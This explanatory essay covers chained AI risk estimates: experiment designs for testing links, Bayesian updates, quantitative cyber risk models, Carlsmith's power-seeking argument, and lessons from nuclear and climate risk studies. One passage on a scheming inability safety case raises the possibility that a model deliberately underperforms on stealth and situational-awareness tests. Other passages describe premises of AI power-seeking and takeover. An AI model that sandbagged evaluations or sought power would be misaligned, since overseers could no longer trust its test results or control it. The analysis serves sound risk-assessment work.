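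Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) take a middle position in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*. They welcome experiments on intermediate steps because analyses without them are likely to be biased, but they warn that even experiments cannot overcome some problems that arise mainly in studies of these steps. The critics have the better argument when the goal is a risk estimate, because that depends on the size of the effect as well as its existence. Separate experiments are still worth running, since they can show which links deserve a more expensive test.

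### Testing two links on the same people

The simplest improvement is to let the same participants continue from one step to the next, using whatever they produced. If researchers assign AI at random and measure the final outcome, they don't need the joining formula. The formula's conditions matter only if the researchers want to explain the result or predict a case they did not test.

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) proposes several designs that also help with the explanation. In a parallel design, researchers randomly split the sample into two experiments. In a laboratory version, they would assign AI at random in both. Everyone in the first experiment would attempt both steps and start step two with their own product. In the second experiment, the researchers would choose at random who starts step two with a working product.

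In the example of the novices and experts, the second experiment would show that a working product raises success at step two by 50 points. Combining this with the effect of AI on step one would give a predicted uplift of 25 points. The first experiment would show no uplift, and the difference would reveal that the two steps depend on different people. Supplying the product also lets many more participants attempt step two, which helps when few get that far on their own.

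This design assumes that a product supplied by the researchers works like one that participants made themselves. It may not, because someone who is given a password to a network does not learn its layout, as they would by breaking in. To calculate exactly how much of the effect passes through the intermediate result, the researchers must also assume that AI does not change the effect of that result for any individual. It is not enough for this to hold on average. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto give a hypothetical population in which it does, but their formula gives zero when the true effect is 1. Without this assumption, the design gives a range of possible effects, which is sometimes narrow enough to show whether the effect is positive or negative.

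In a crossover design, each participant goes through both conditions. A person might do both steps with AI, then repeat step two without it, starting from the same intermediate result. This comes closer to observing what would have happened to the same person in the other condition. But it requires that nothing carries over from the first round, and people who learned a laboratory technique from an AI in that round will still know it in the second.

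Researchers often can't set the intermediate result directly, particularly if it is a skill or an opinion, but they can randomly encourage some participants to change it. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes an experiment that used financial rewards to encourage people to learn about retirement plans. A trial of AI uplift could similarly pay some participants to practise between sessions. The results would apply mainly to people who respond to the encouragement, and they may not resemble an attacker.

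Researchers can also interfere with a link and see whether the effect disappears. Spencer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen to write the essay normally changed their minds afterwards, but not if they had taken a pill they believed would make them tense. This suggested that unexplained tension caused the change. In a biology trial, researchers could stop the AI from interpreting photographs and see whether its benefit shrinks. This works only if the restriction affects nothing else the AI does for participants.

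These designs are easiest to use when an AI agent carries out the steps, because testers can copy both the agent and its environment. In a cyber range, they could save the state of the network after an older model has completed the first half of an attack, then let a newer model continue from there. If the newer model finishes 60% of attacks from its own halfway points but only 35% from the older model's, its better start accounts for 25 percentage points of its success rate. Nothing carries over between runs, and testers can repeat each combination enough times that chance has little effect on the results.

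## How much should a confirmed or failed link change the estimated risk?

Even a trial that follows the same people through two links leaves the rest of the chain untested, so a risk estimate has to combine the measured links with judgements about the others. Those judgements are also probabilities, but they are measures of someone's confidence that a link holds at all rather than of how often a step succeeds.

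### The arithmetic of belief

Suppose a chain has five links, and an analyst gives each one a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The whole chain then has a 0.5⁵, or about 3%, chance of holding. The next table shows how this chance changes as tests confirm links with certainty.

| Links proved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chain | 3% | 6% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

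Even after four confirmations, the estimate is only 50%, because the untested link sets a ceiling. More evidence about the other four can't raise it. (The table assumes that confirming one link doesn't change the analyst's view of the rest, which is often false.)

A confirmed link should change the estimated risk a lot only if the link was in real doubt. Proving a link divides the estimate for the whole chain by the probability the link had before. The estimate therefore rises by only about 5% if the analyst was already 95% sure of the link, but tenfold if the analyst had given it a 10% chance.

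Tests are imperfect. For example, a link might pass a test 90% of the time if it holds and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Of 100 links that each have a 50% chance of holding, we would expect 50 to hold and 45 of those to pass. We would also expect 15 of the 50 that don't hold to pass. So 45 of the 60 passes are correct, and a pass raises a link's probability from 50% to 75%. If four links in a five-link chain pass such a test and the fifth is untested, the chain's probability is 0.75⁴ × 0.5, or about 16%, compared with 50% if the tests were perfect.

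How much a pass should raise the probability depends on the ratio between how often the test passes links that hold and how often it passes links that don't, here 90% to 30%. If the test passed 80% of the links that don't hold, a pass would raise the probability only from 50% to 53%. Evaluators rarely know how often a test passes links that don't hold. For example, a high score on written biology questions is weak evidence that a model can help a novice complete laboratory work if models that can't do so also score well. Repeating a test with the same flaw adds little evidence, because a link that passed by mistake will probably pass again.

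### Why a missing link can settle the matter

If a link fails the same test, its probability falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the probability of the whole chain falls from 3.1% to 0.8%. A pass would have raised the chain's probability to 4.7%. If a test could prove that a necessary link is missing, the chain's probability would fall to zero, however strong the evidence for the other links.

A company can show that a chain can't lead to harm by finding just one missing link, which is why AI companies have often argued that their models lack a capability the harm requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes this argument, called inability, as one of three usual foundations for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The other two, control (safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model) and alignment (the model is unlikely to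 attempt harm), try to break the chain at other links.

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a scheming AI would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests indicated the model lacked at least one of these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the structure of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

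The argument is stronger because it needs only one of the abilities to be missing. If someone is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness, and the two judgements are independent, the probability that it lacks at least one is 96%. But both judgements would be wrong if the model deliberately did badly on both sets of tests, and that possibility could reduce the figure to little more than 80%. The argument also assumes that severe harm requires both abilities. Someone who is only 70% sure of that can get no more than about 67% confidence from the argument (0.96 × 0.7).

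Barrett and colleagues questioned that requirement by pointing to accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither accident was sabotage, but both happened without any stealth, which suggests that an AI might do great damage with a single change that passes ordinary checks.

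The reviewers thought the tests supported a narrower conclusion than Google DeepMind drew. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They considered how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They did not publish numbers for these likelihoods, partly because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been very subjective.

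### What a null result is worth

Even a perfectly run trial that finds no significant effect can be weak evidence that AI can't help novices. The 2025 laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. Suppose AI either doubles the odds or does nothing, both are equally likely beforehand, and the trial has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. Finding no effect would then lower the probability that AI doubles the odds from 50% to about 40%.

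| Chance of detecting a real doubling | Probability of a doubling after a null result | Probability after a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 40% | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

A null result from the smaller trial lowers the probability only from 50% to 40%, whereas a significant result would have raised it to 88%. So a small trial can justify concern but is much less able to remove it.

A small number of failed attempts does not prove that an AI model can't complete a link. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

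Evidence of inability also goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the AI Security Institute's hardened cyber range, but two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Barrett and colleagues were especially concerned that Google DeepMind's argument relied on the absence of some abilities the company was trying to build because they make a product more useful. They wanted the company to state what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held. Evidence that a model *can* do something dangerous usually stays valid longer, at least until defenders adapt, since attackers can keep using an old model if its weights are public.

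### How formal risk models combine links

Inability arguments look for one broken link, whereas quantitative risk models estimate them all. Murray and colleagues proposed a six-step method for doing this in December 2025:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent a much larger number of possible attacks.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
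4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each level of capability would change the factors.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

The same group built nine cyber risk models this way for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The probability of success is itself calculated from a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

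To connect these factors to AI benchmark results, the researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two hacking benchmarks. They asked the experts to imagine that a given task was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve, and then to estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with that model would get into a company's network.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose criminal groups try to extort small companies by locking their files.

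| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $6 million | $21.6 million |

Without AI, the groups make 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed, which gives 20 successful attacks. With AI, they make 2,000 attempts and 3.6% succeed, which gives 72.

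In a real model of this kind, incident records would provide some of the numbers in the first column, such as the average damage, and experts would estimate the rest. The numbers in the second column would be judgements. The only measurement of the AI would be its benchmark score, which isn't in the table.

A link test can replace one of these judgements with a measurement. If an experiment found that groups with AI take control of a network 80% of the time, instead of the 60% experts had guessed, the expected damage would rise by a third, to $28.8 million. In this example, AI also doubles the number of attempts, but an experiment on how often attacks succeed would not test that.

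The experts give a best guess and a range for each estimate. The simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who expects AI to help with one factor may expect it to help with the others too. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are and how much they disagree, but all of them could still be wrong.

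Collecting the estimates is slow. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per scenario in each of two rounds, so the human panel covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the scenario that both estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable model, although the question ruled that out.

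Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline. But when the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a draft model, the expert reviewing it objected to all three. This suggests a knowledgeable reviewer can catch some bad numbers, though the test involved only one person.

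The best AI of October 2025 increased the modeled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. Two simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The method ignores the possibility that a better chance of success would attract more attackers, and it doesn't fully capture rare but enormous losses. The numbers are more useful for finding exactly where experts disagree.

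In an earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the group expects evaluations and uplift studies to replace some of the experts' judgement over time.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known numerical chain about AI is based on much less measurement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

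| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how to gain power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
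| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

The link probabilities are personal judgements, and Carlsmith warned against taking them too seriously. The total was about 1% with low estimates for every link and about 40% with high ones. By May 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

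The table also shows how confirming a premise would change the estimate. Someone who thinks recent AI agents have confirmed the first two premises, but accepts the other four numbers, should estimate about 10%. Proving only the third premise would raise the original 5% to about 13%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) used a list of claims close to Carlsmith's, so readers can consider the evidence for one step without accepting or rejecting the whole argument.

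### Does splitting a claim make it look too unlikely?

Some critics think Carlsmith's method almost guarantees a low estimate. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives a political example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and therefore about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

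Yudkowsky, a researcher known for early warnings about AI, sees three errors in this kind of reasoning. First, when people imagine the earlier stages succeeding, they don't adjust their estimates for the later stages enough. If Trump won four stages that Silver had thought doubtful, Trump was probably a stronger candidate than Silver believed, and more likely to win the next two. Second, people treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. Third, people tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

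In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% estimate comes mostly from the method of multiplying the probabilities of six premises. If people tend to give every step about 50%, six steps will produce about 1.5% and three steps 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection and included a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is also about 5%, but this is a weak check because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and deliberately kept the versions consistent. Soares's numbers are a better check. Soares gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%, compared with 69% for the six-premise version. Splitting the argument further lowered Soares's estimate by eight points, but the gap between Soares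 and Carlsmith was more than 60 points in both versions. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about AI, particularly how hard it is to build safely and how well society would respond to early disasters.

Soares also points out that a different choice of steps can make *survival* look unlikely. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research community is competent. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that humanity might not need all three, so the claim that it does should have its own probability. Whether every step is necessary is a question for any threat chain. Carlsmith accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, so the 5% estimate was strictly a lower bound, though Carlsmith did not think the missing routes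 made up most of the risk.

Carlsmith's broader defence of multiplying probabilities across steps is that some claims require many things to happen. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is extremely unlikely, and listing the steps shows why. This defence supports the method itself, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but the numbers or the list of steps can still be wrong. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way is too strong. One comment on his post quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who said that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

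A stage-by-stage estimate can also improve under criticism. The example Yudkowsky criticized most harshly was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman, who responds in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, had already revised the estimate after discussing it with others. The new version left out steps that were very likely to succeed and allowed much less for unlisted failures.

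### Why detailed stories can seem too likely

People who hear a threat chain as a single story may make the opposite mistake and judge it too likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to rank possible results of a tennis match. Most thought a star player was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. That is impossible, because the player loses the first set in both cases and the first case also requires a win. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. Extra detail makes a story more vivid, but each added detail also has to be true for the whole story to happen.

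Splitting a story into steps is a good way to avoid exaggerating its risk, because it forces people to notice how much has to go right for the attacker. But looking for alternative routes can bring the exaggeration back. If an analyst lists ten independent routes to a harm and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works comes to about 65%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the combined chance should be about 18%.

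A threat story can seem too likely when judged as a whole. Splitting it into many steps can make the harm seem too unlikely, while listing many routes to the harm can make it seem too likely. An easy check is to estimate the probability of harm directly, then with a short chain and again with a long one. If the estimates differ greatly, the way the problem was split is affecting the result. Testing links helps more, because people can't default to a guess of 50% when a link's measured success rate is 2% or 98%.

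### Choosing which link to test next

Researchers can't test every link, so they should usually choose the one whose result would change the estimated risk most. Suppose an analyst gives the three links in a chain probabilities of 95%, 50% and 10%, which multiply to a total of 4.75%. The next table compares five possible tests. The last column gives the average size of the change, up or down, weighted by how likely each result is.

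| Test | Total after a pass | Total after a failure | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test of the 95% link | 5% | 0% | 0.5 points |
| Perfect test of the 50% link | 9.5% | 0% | 4.8 points |
| Perfect test of the 10% link | 47.5% | 0% | 8.6 points |
| Good test of the 50% link | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.9 points |
| Poor test of the 10% link | 6.8% | 3.3% | 1.7 points |

A link passes the good test described earlier 90% of the time if it holds and 30% of the time if it doesn't. For the poor test, the rates are 60% and 40%.

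If tests were perfect, researchers should start with the link they most doubt. If that link has a 10% chance of holding, the test will probably rule out the chain, but a pass would raise the estimated risk tenfold. Testing a link with a 95% chance of holding is nearly pointless, even though it's the most likely to pass. When tests are imperfect, a good test of a moderately doubtful link can be more useful than a poor test of a very doubtful one.

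The best test also depends on what people would do with the result. If a government would act only when the risk exceeded 10%, a perfect test of the 10% link is the only one in the table that could lead it to act. A cheaper test might still be useful if finding that a link failed would let the government drop safeguards it already has.

In the persuasion chain, another experiment showing that chatbots change opinions would be like testing the 95% link. A study of how many voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot and then vote differently could change the estimate far more. In the cyber chain, a network with active defenders is now a better test than more security puzzles.

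Formal models can make this choice more systematic. Murray and colleagues suggest checking which uncertain factor most affects the upper end of the risk estimate, and which disagreements between experts most affect the total. In their cyber study, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, than about the probability that each step would succeed. If that holds in other scenarios, finding out how many criminals use AI, and how often, could improve the estimates more than another hacking benchmark.

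## Have risk estimates built link by link matched what later happened?

In nuclear power and climate science, researchers have built long causal chains from parts they could test separately, and they could compare the results with later events. Reactor studies were good at identifying how a serious accident might happen, but much less reliable at estimating how often such accidents would occur. In climate science, researchers can check the physical steps against observations, but not the final claim that one company's emissions caused a particular loss.

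### Event trees and fault trees

A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if cooling fails. To estimate how likely this is, engineers draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches each time a safeguard either works or fails. In this example, with invented numbers, the fault is a leak in the cooling system. The electricity supply fails after 0.1% of leaks, emergency cooling fails 0.4% of the time when it has power, and the containment building fails to hold the radioactivity after 10% of melts.

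| Electricity | Emergency cooling | Containment building | Result | Share of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Not needed | No melt | 99.5% |
| Works | Fails | Holds | Melt, little release | 0.36% |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Melt, large release | 0.04% |
| Fails | Cannot run | Holds | Melt, little release | 0.09% |
| Fails | Cannot run | Fails | Melt, large release | 0.01% |

The core melts after 0.5% of leaks. If a reactor leaks once in 100 years, its core melts once in 20,000 years and it has a large release once in 200,000 years.

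Serious leaks are too rare for engineers to observe how often emergency cooling fails after one, so they calculate the 0.4% with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose cooling fails if both of two pumps fail, or if someone has left a valve shut. Each pump fails 5% of the time, so both fail 0.25% of the time if their failures are independent. Adding a 0.15% chance of a shut valve gives 0.4%. Pumps and valves are common in other industries, so there are records of how often they fail.

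### The 1975 study and its critics

Before engineers had these methods, officials relied on expert opinion. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

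The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power and wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, as *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), acknowledges. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to direct a study that took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). With the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. The study put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. According to its summary, an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite doing so.

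The NRC then asked a group of outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded that event trees and fault trees were a sound method, but that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. They could not tell whether its estimates were too high or too low. The study gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which raised its estimates, but it also handled failures with a shared cause poorly, which probably lowered them. It examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100, many of which lacked an automatic safety feature that made one kind of meltdown ten times less likely at one of the two.

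One calculation that Lewis and colleagues criticized concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, and the study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. If the rods failed independently, this would be one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affected all three, it would be one in a million. The study used the geometric mean of these two numbers (the square root of their product), which is one in a billion. Their ordinary average would have been 500 times higher. The reviewers thought it better to publish a range than to choose a single number this way.

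The NRC disavowed the study's summary after the review. The study might have been forgotten if a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not partly melted in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding.

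Three Mile Island therefore supported the study's account of how a core might melt, but not its estimate of how often. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt within the first 500 is only about 2.5%. This is some evidence that the estimate was too low, although the chance would be about 12% at the upper end of the study's range.

### One cause, several failures

Reactors have several safeguards so that one can fail without causing a disaster. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100. The product rule then gives one in a million. But suppose that one in ten of these failures has a shared cause that disables all three safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each safeguard still fails once in 100 attempts, so testing them separately would give the same results as before.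 Yet all three now fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times as often as the product rule gives.

A mundane cause can disable several backups at once. In 1975, resin beads from a water treatment system at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin got into a storage tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. Earlier that year, someone at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned through control cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling on one reactor, partly because the plant had not properly separated the cables of its backup systems. Operators used other equipment to prevent a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues noted that nobody reading the 1975 study would have expected fire to be an important cause of accidents.

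They listed eight kinds of event that could defeat several safeguards at once, including earthquakes, floods and tsunamis. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. An analyst who assumed the generators would fail independently would have considered the loss of so many at once almost impossible.

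The same problem arose in the laboratory trial with novices, where successes clustered in the same people. But engineers can often find a shared cause of reactor failures by inspecting the plant, for instance by checking whether all the generators are in the same basement. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the best protection was to guard against the fires, floods and other events that start such failures.

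### Scoring near misses

Lewis and colleagues also wanted the NRC to analyse real partial failures with the same methods. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up a programme to do so. Its analysts estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor core, using methods described in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

If equipment was broken but no accident began, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage while it was broken. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes the basic calculation for a pump that had been broken for six months without anyone knowing. Analysts set the pump's chance of working to zero and run the model again. In the event tree above, losing one pump would raise the chance that emergency cooling fails from 0.4% to about 5%. The chance of a melt during those six months would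 rise by about 0.0002. If a leak had happened while the pump was broken, the score would be the probability of a melt given that leak, about 0.05.

An event usually counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and it counts as a significant precursor if its score is at least one in 1,000. These are some of the significant precursors.

| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975: fire disables emergency cooling | 0.4 |
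| Rancho Seco, 1978: instruments fail, and operators respond too late to keep water in the steam generators | 0.3 |
| Kewaunee, 1975: clogged strainers on all emergency feedwater pumps | 0.03 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: damaged reactor vessel lid and possible faults in emergency cooling | 0.006 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977: a pressure relief valve sticks open | 0.001 |

The last event resembled the start of the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Its low score may still be reasonable, because operators will usually notice such a leak and stop it. But the score depends heavily on how likely they are to misunderstand what is happening, and human error was one of the hardest things to estimate in the 1975 study.

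Precursors can show whether safety is improving without waiting for a meltdown. The NRC lists more than 30 significant precursors in the 1970s, 12 in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and one between 2000 and its July 2024 report. The programme depends on plants reporting their problems. For 2024, the NRC counted 165 event reports, of which 24 needed analysis as potential precursors.

The scores also provide a rough check on the 1975 estimate. The scores for the significant precursors from 1973 to 1979 add up to almost 1, so we would expect about one core melt from events like these. There was one, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves out of the list because the core was damaged. The 1975 estimate implies only 0.025 melts in 500 reactor-years. This comparison favours the precursor scores, but less than it seems to, because two events account for most of the total. The NRC also calculated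 the scores after Three Mile Island, so they were not predictions.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years by the time of Fukushima, the third famous core-melt accident after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The next table shows how well different core-melt rates fit that record, assuming that accidents are independent and the rate is the same everywhere.

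| Core melt rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 240,000 | 0.06 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the 1975 estimate) | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1 in 4,000 (the top of its range) | 3.75 | 72% |

The first row comes from *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, in which the engineering firm Science Applications, Inc., defended the 1975 study. The firm argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, and could not have underestimated it by more than a factor of four. The first claim fits the later record very badly. The second fits better, since three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is one in 5,000, exactly four times the 1975 estimate.

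The 1975 estimate itself is harder to judge. It was for American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Without Chernobyl, the chance of seeing at least two accidents at the estimated rate is about 17%, which is too high to refute the estimate. If we count melted reactors instead, the chance of seeing at least the five that melted is only 0.1%. But three of the five melted because of the same tsunami, so that calculation repeats the mistake of treating common-cause failures as independent.

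Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, reached a stronger conclusion. Raju used Bayesian methods, which start with a range of possible accident rates and give more weight to those that fit the record. The analysis found, with very high confidence, that the industry's predictions were inconsistent with the record. This result held under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards varied over time and between regions. Raju also thinks the industry's position on who should pay for accidents shows that it does not believe its own numbers.

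How badly the models failed depends partly on which prediction is tested. Some predictions are far lower than the 1975 estimate. For example, the manufacturer Areva predicted one case of core damage in 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor, according to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. Accidents at older plants are a good reason to doubt that anyone can calculate such a small number accurately, though they cannot directly refute a claim about a new design.

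Severe accidents are easier to count than core melts. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) used historical data to estimate a 14% chance, over a five-year period, of an accident somewhere in the world at the top of the international nuclear event scale, such as Chernobyl or Fukushima. The rate from the 1975 study would give 400 reactors about a 10% chance of *any* core melt in five years, and most melts in that study's estimates would do little harm outside the plant.

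The models' omissions may matter more than their arithmetic. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its risk models for all American plants only in December 2017, more than six years after Fukushima. As of July 2024, most of the models still left out fires and floods inside the plant, and analysts had to judge these separately.

In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) say they think link-by-link models have improved a great deal but are still weak at estimating the overall level of risk. They recommend combining the models with statistics on actual accidents and precursors.

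### Tracing climate damage to emissions

To show that greenhouse gas emissions caused a local harm, scientists can assess each step separately. Suppose a lake's fish population has collapsed. Ecologists might show that warmer water killed the fish, and climate scientists might show that emissions warmed the lake. Alternatively, scientists can do a single analysis that runs from emissions to fish. For example, they could simulate the lake with and without human emissions, predict the fish population in each case, and see which prediction fits the observed decline.

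Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues (2010) wrote *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Under its rule for the first approach, a conclusion that depends on several steps is generally no stronger than its weakest step. If scientists are 95% sure that emissions warmed the lake but only 70% sure that warming killed the fish, they should be at most 70% sure that emissions killed the fish by warming the lake.

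The rule sets a maximum. If the two judgements are independent, the combined confidence is about 67%. For a chain of five independent steps at 90% each, the combined confidence is 59%, but someone who reported the confidence of the weakest step would say 90%.

A single analysis can avoid some of this loss by comparing its final prediction with an observed result. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, used "end-to-end" in a different sense, for linking individual fossil fuel companies' emissions to global warming, then to extreme heat in particular regions, and finally to lost economic output. By comparing the actual world with a simulated one without a company's emissions, they estimated that emissions linked to Chevron very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. The losses fell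 disproportionately on tropical regions that had contributed least to warming.

Their method carries the uncertainty in each step through to the final number, which is better than assessing the steps separately and leaving readers to combine them. But that number still comes from a chain of models and can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the economy of a world in which Chevron never produced oil. Estimates of AI's effect on an election have the same problem, since nobody can rerun the election without AI.

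The first and last steps of the estimate are the most open to criticism. The last step relies on past statistical relationships between heat and economic growth, which are much less certain than the physics of warming. In the first step, most of the emissions come from customers burning the companies' fuel, and if Chevron had not sold it, another company might have. The estimate can therefore show how much damage the emissions did, but not how much would have been avoided if Chevron had stayed out of the business.

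This second objection matters in court, where many cases depend on whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's actions. Callahan and Mankin's argument that the scientific case for liability is closed goes too far, because their estimates can't show what other companies would have done. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and that none had led to liability damages.

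### What carries over to AI threat chains

Three Mile Island suggests that a map of an AI threat chain can show which steps need better safeguards even if its numbers are unreliable. The 1975 study drew attention to small leaks and human error, which would have been valuable even if its core-melt estimate was several times too low. The absolute probabilities in an AI map deserve less trust than those in the reactor studies, because AI evaluators have much less evidence.

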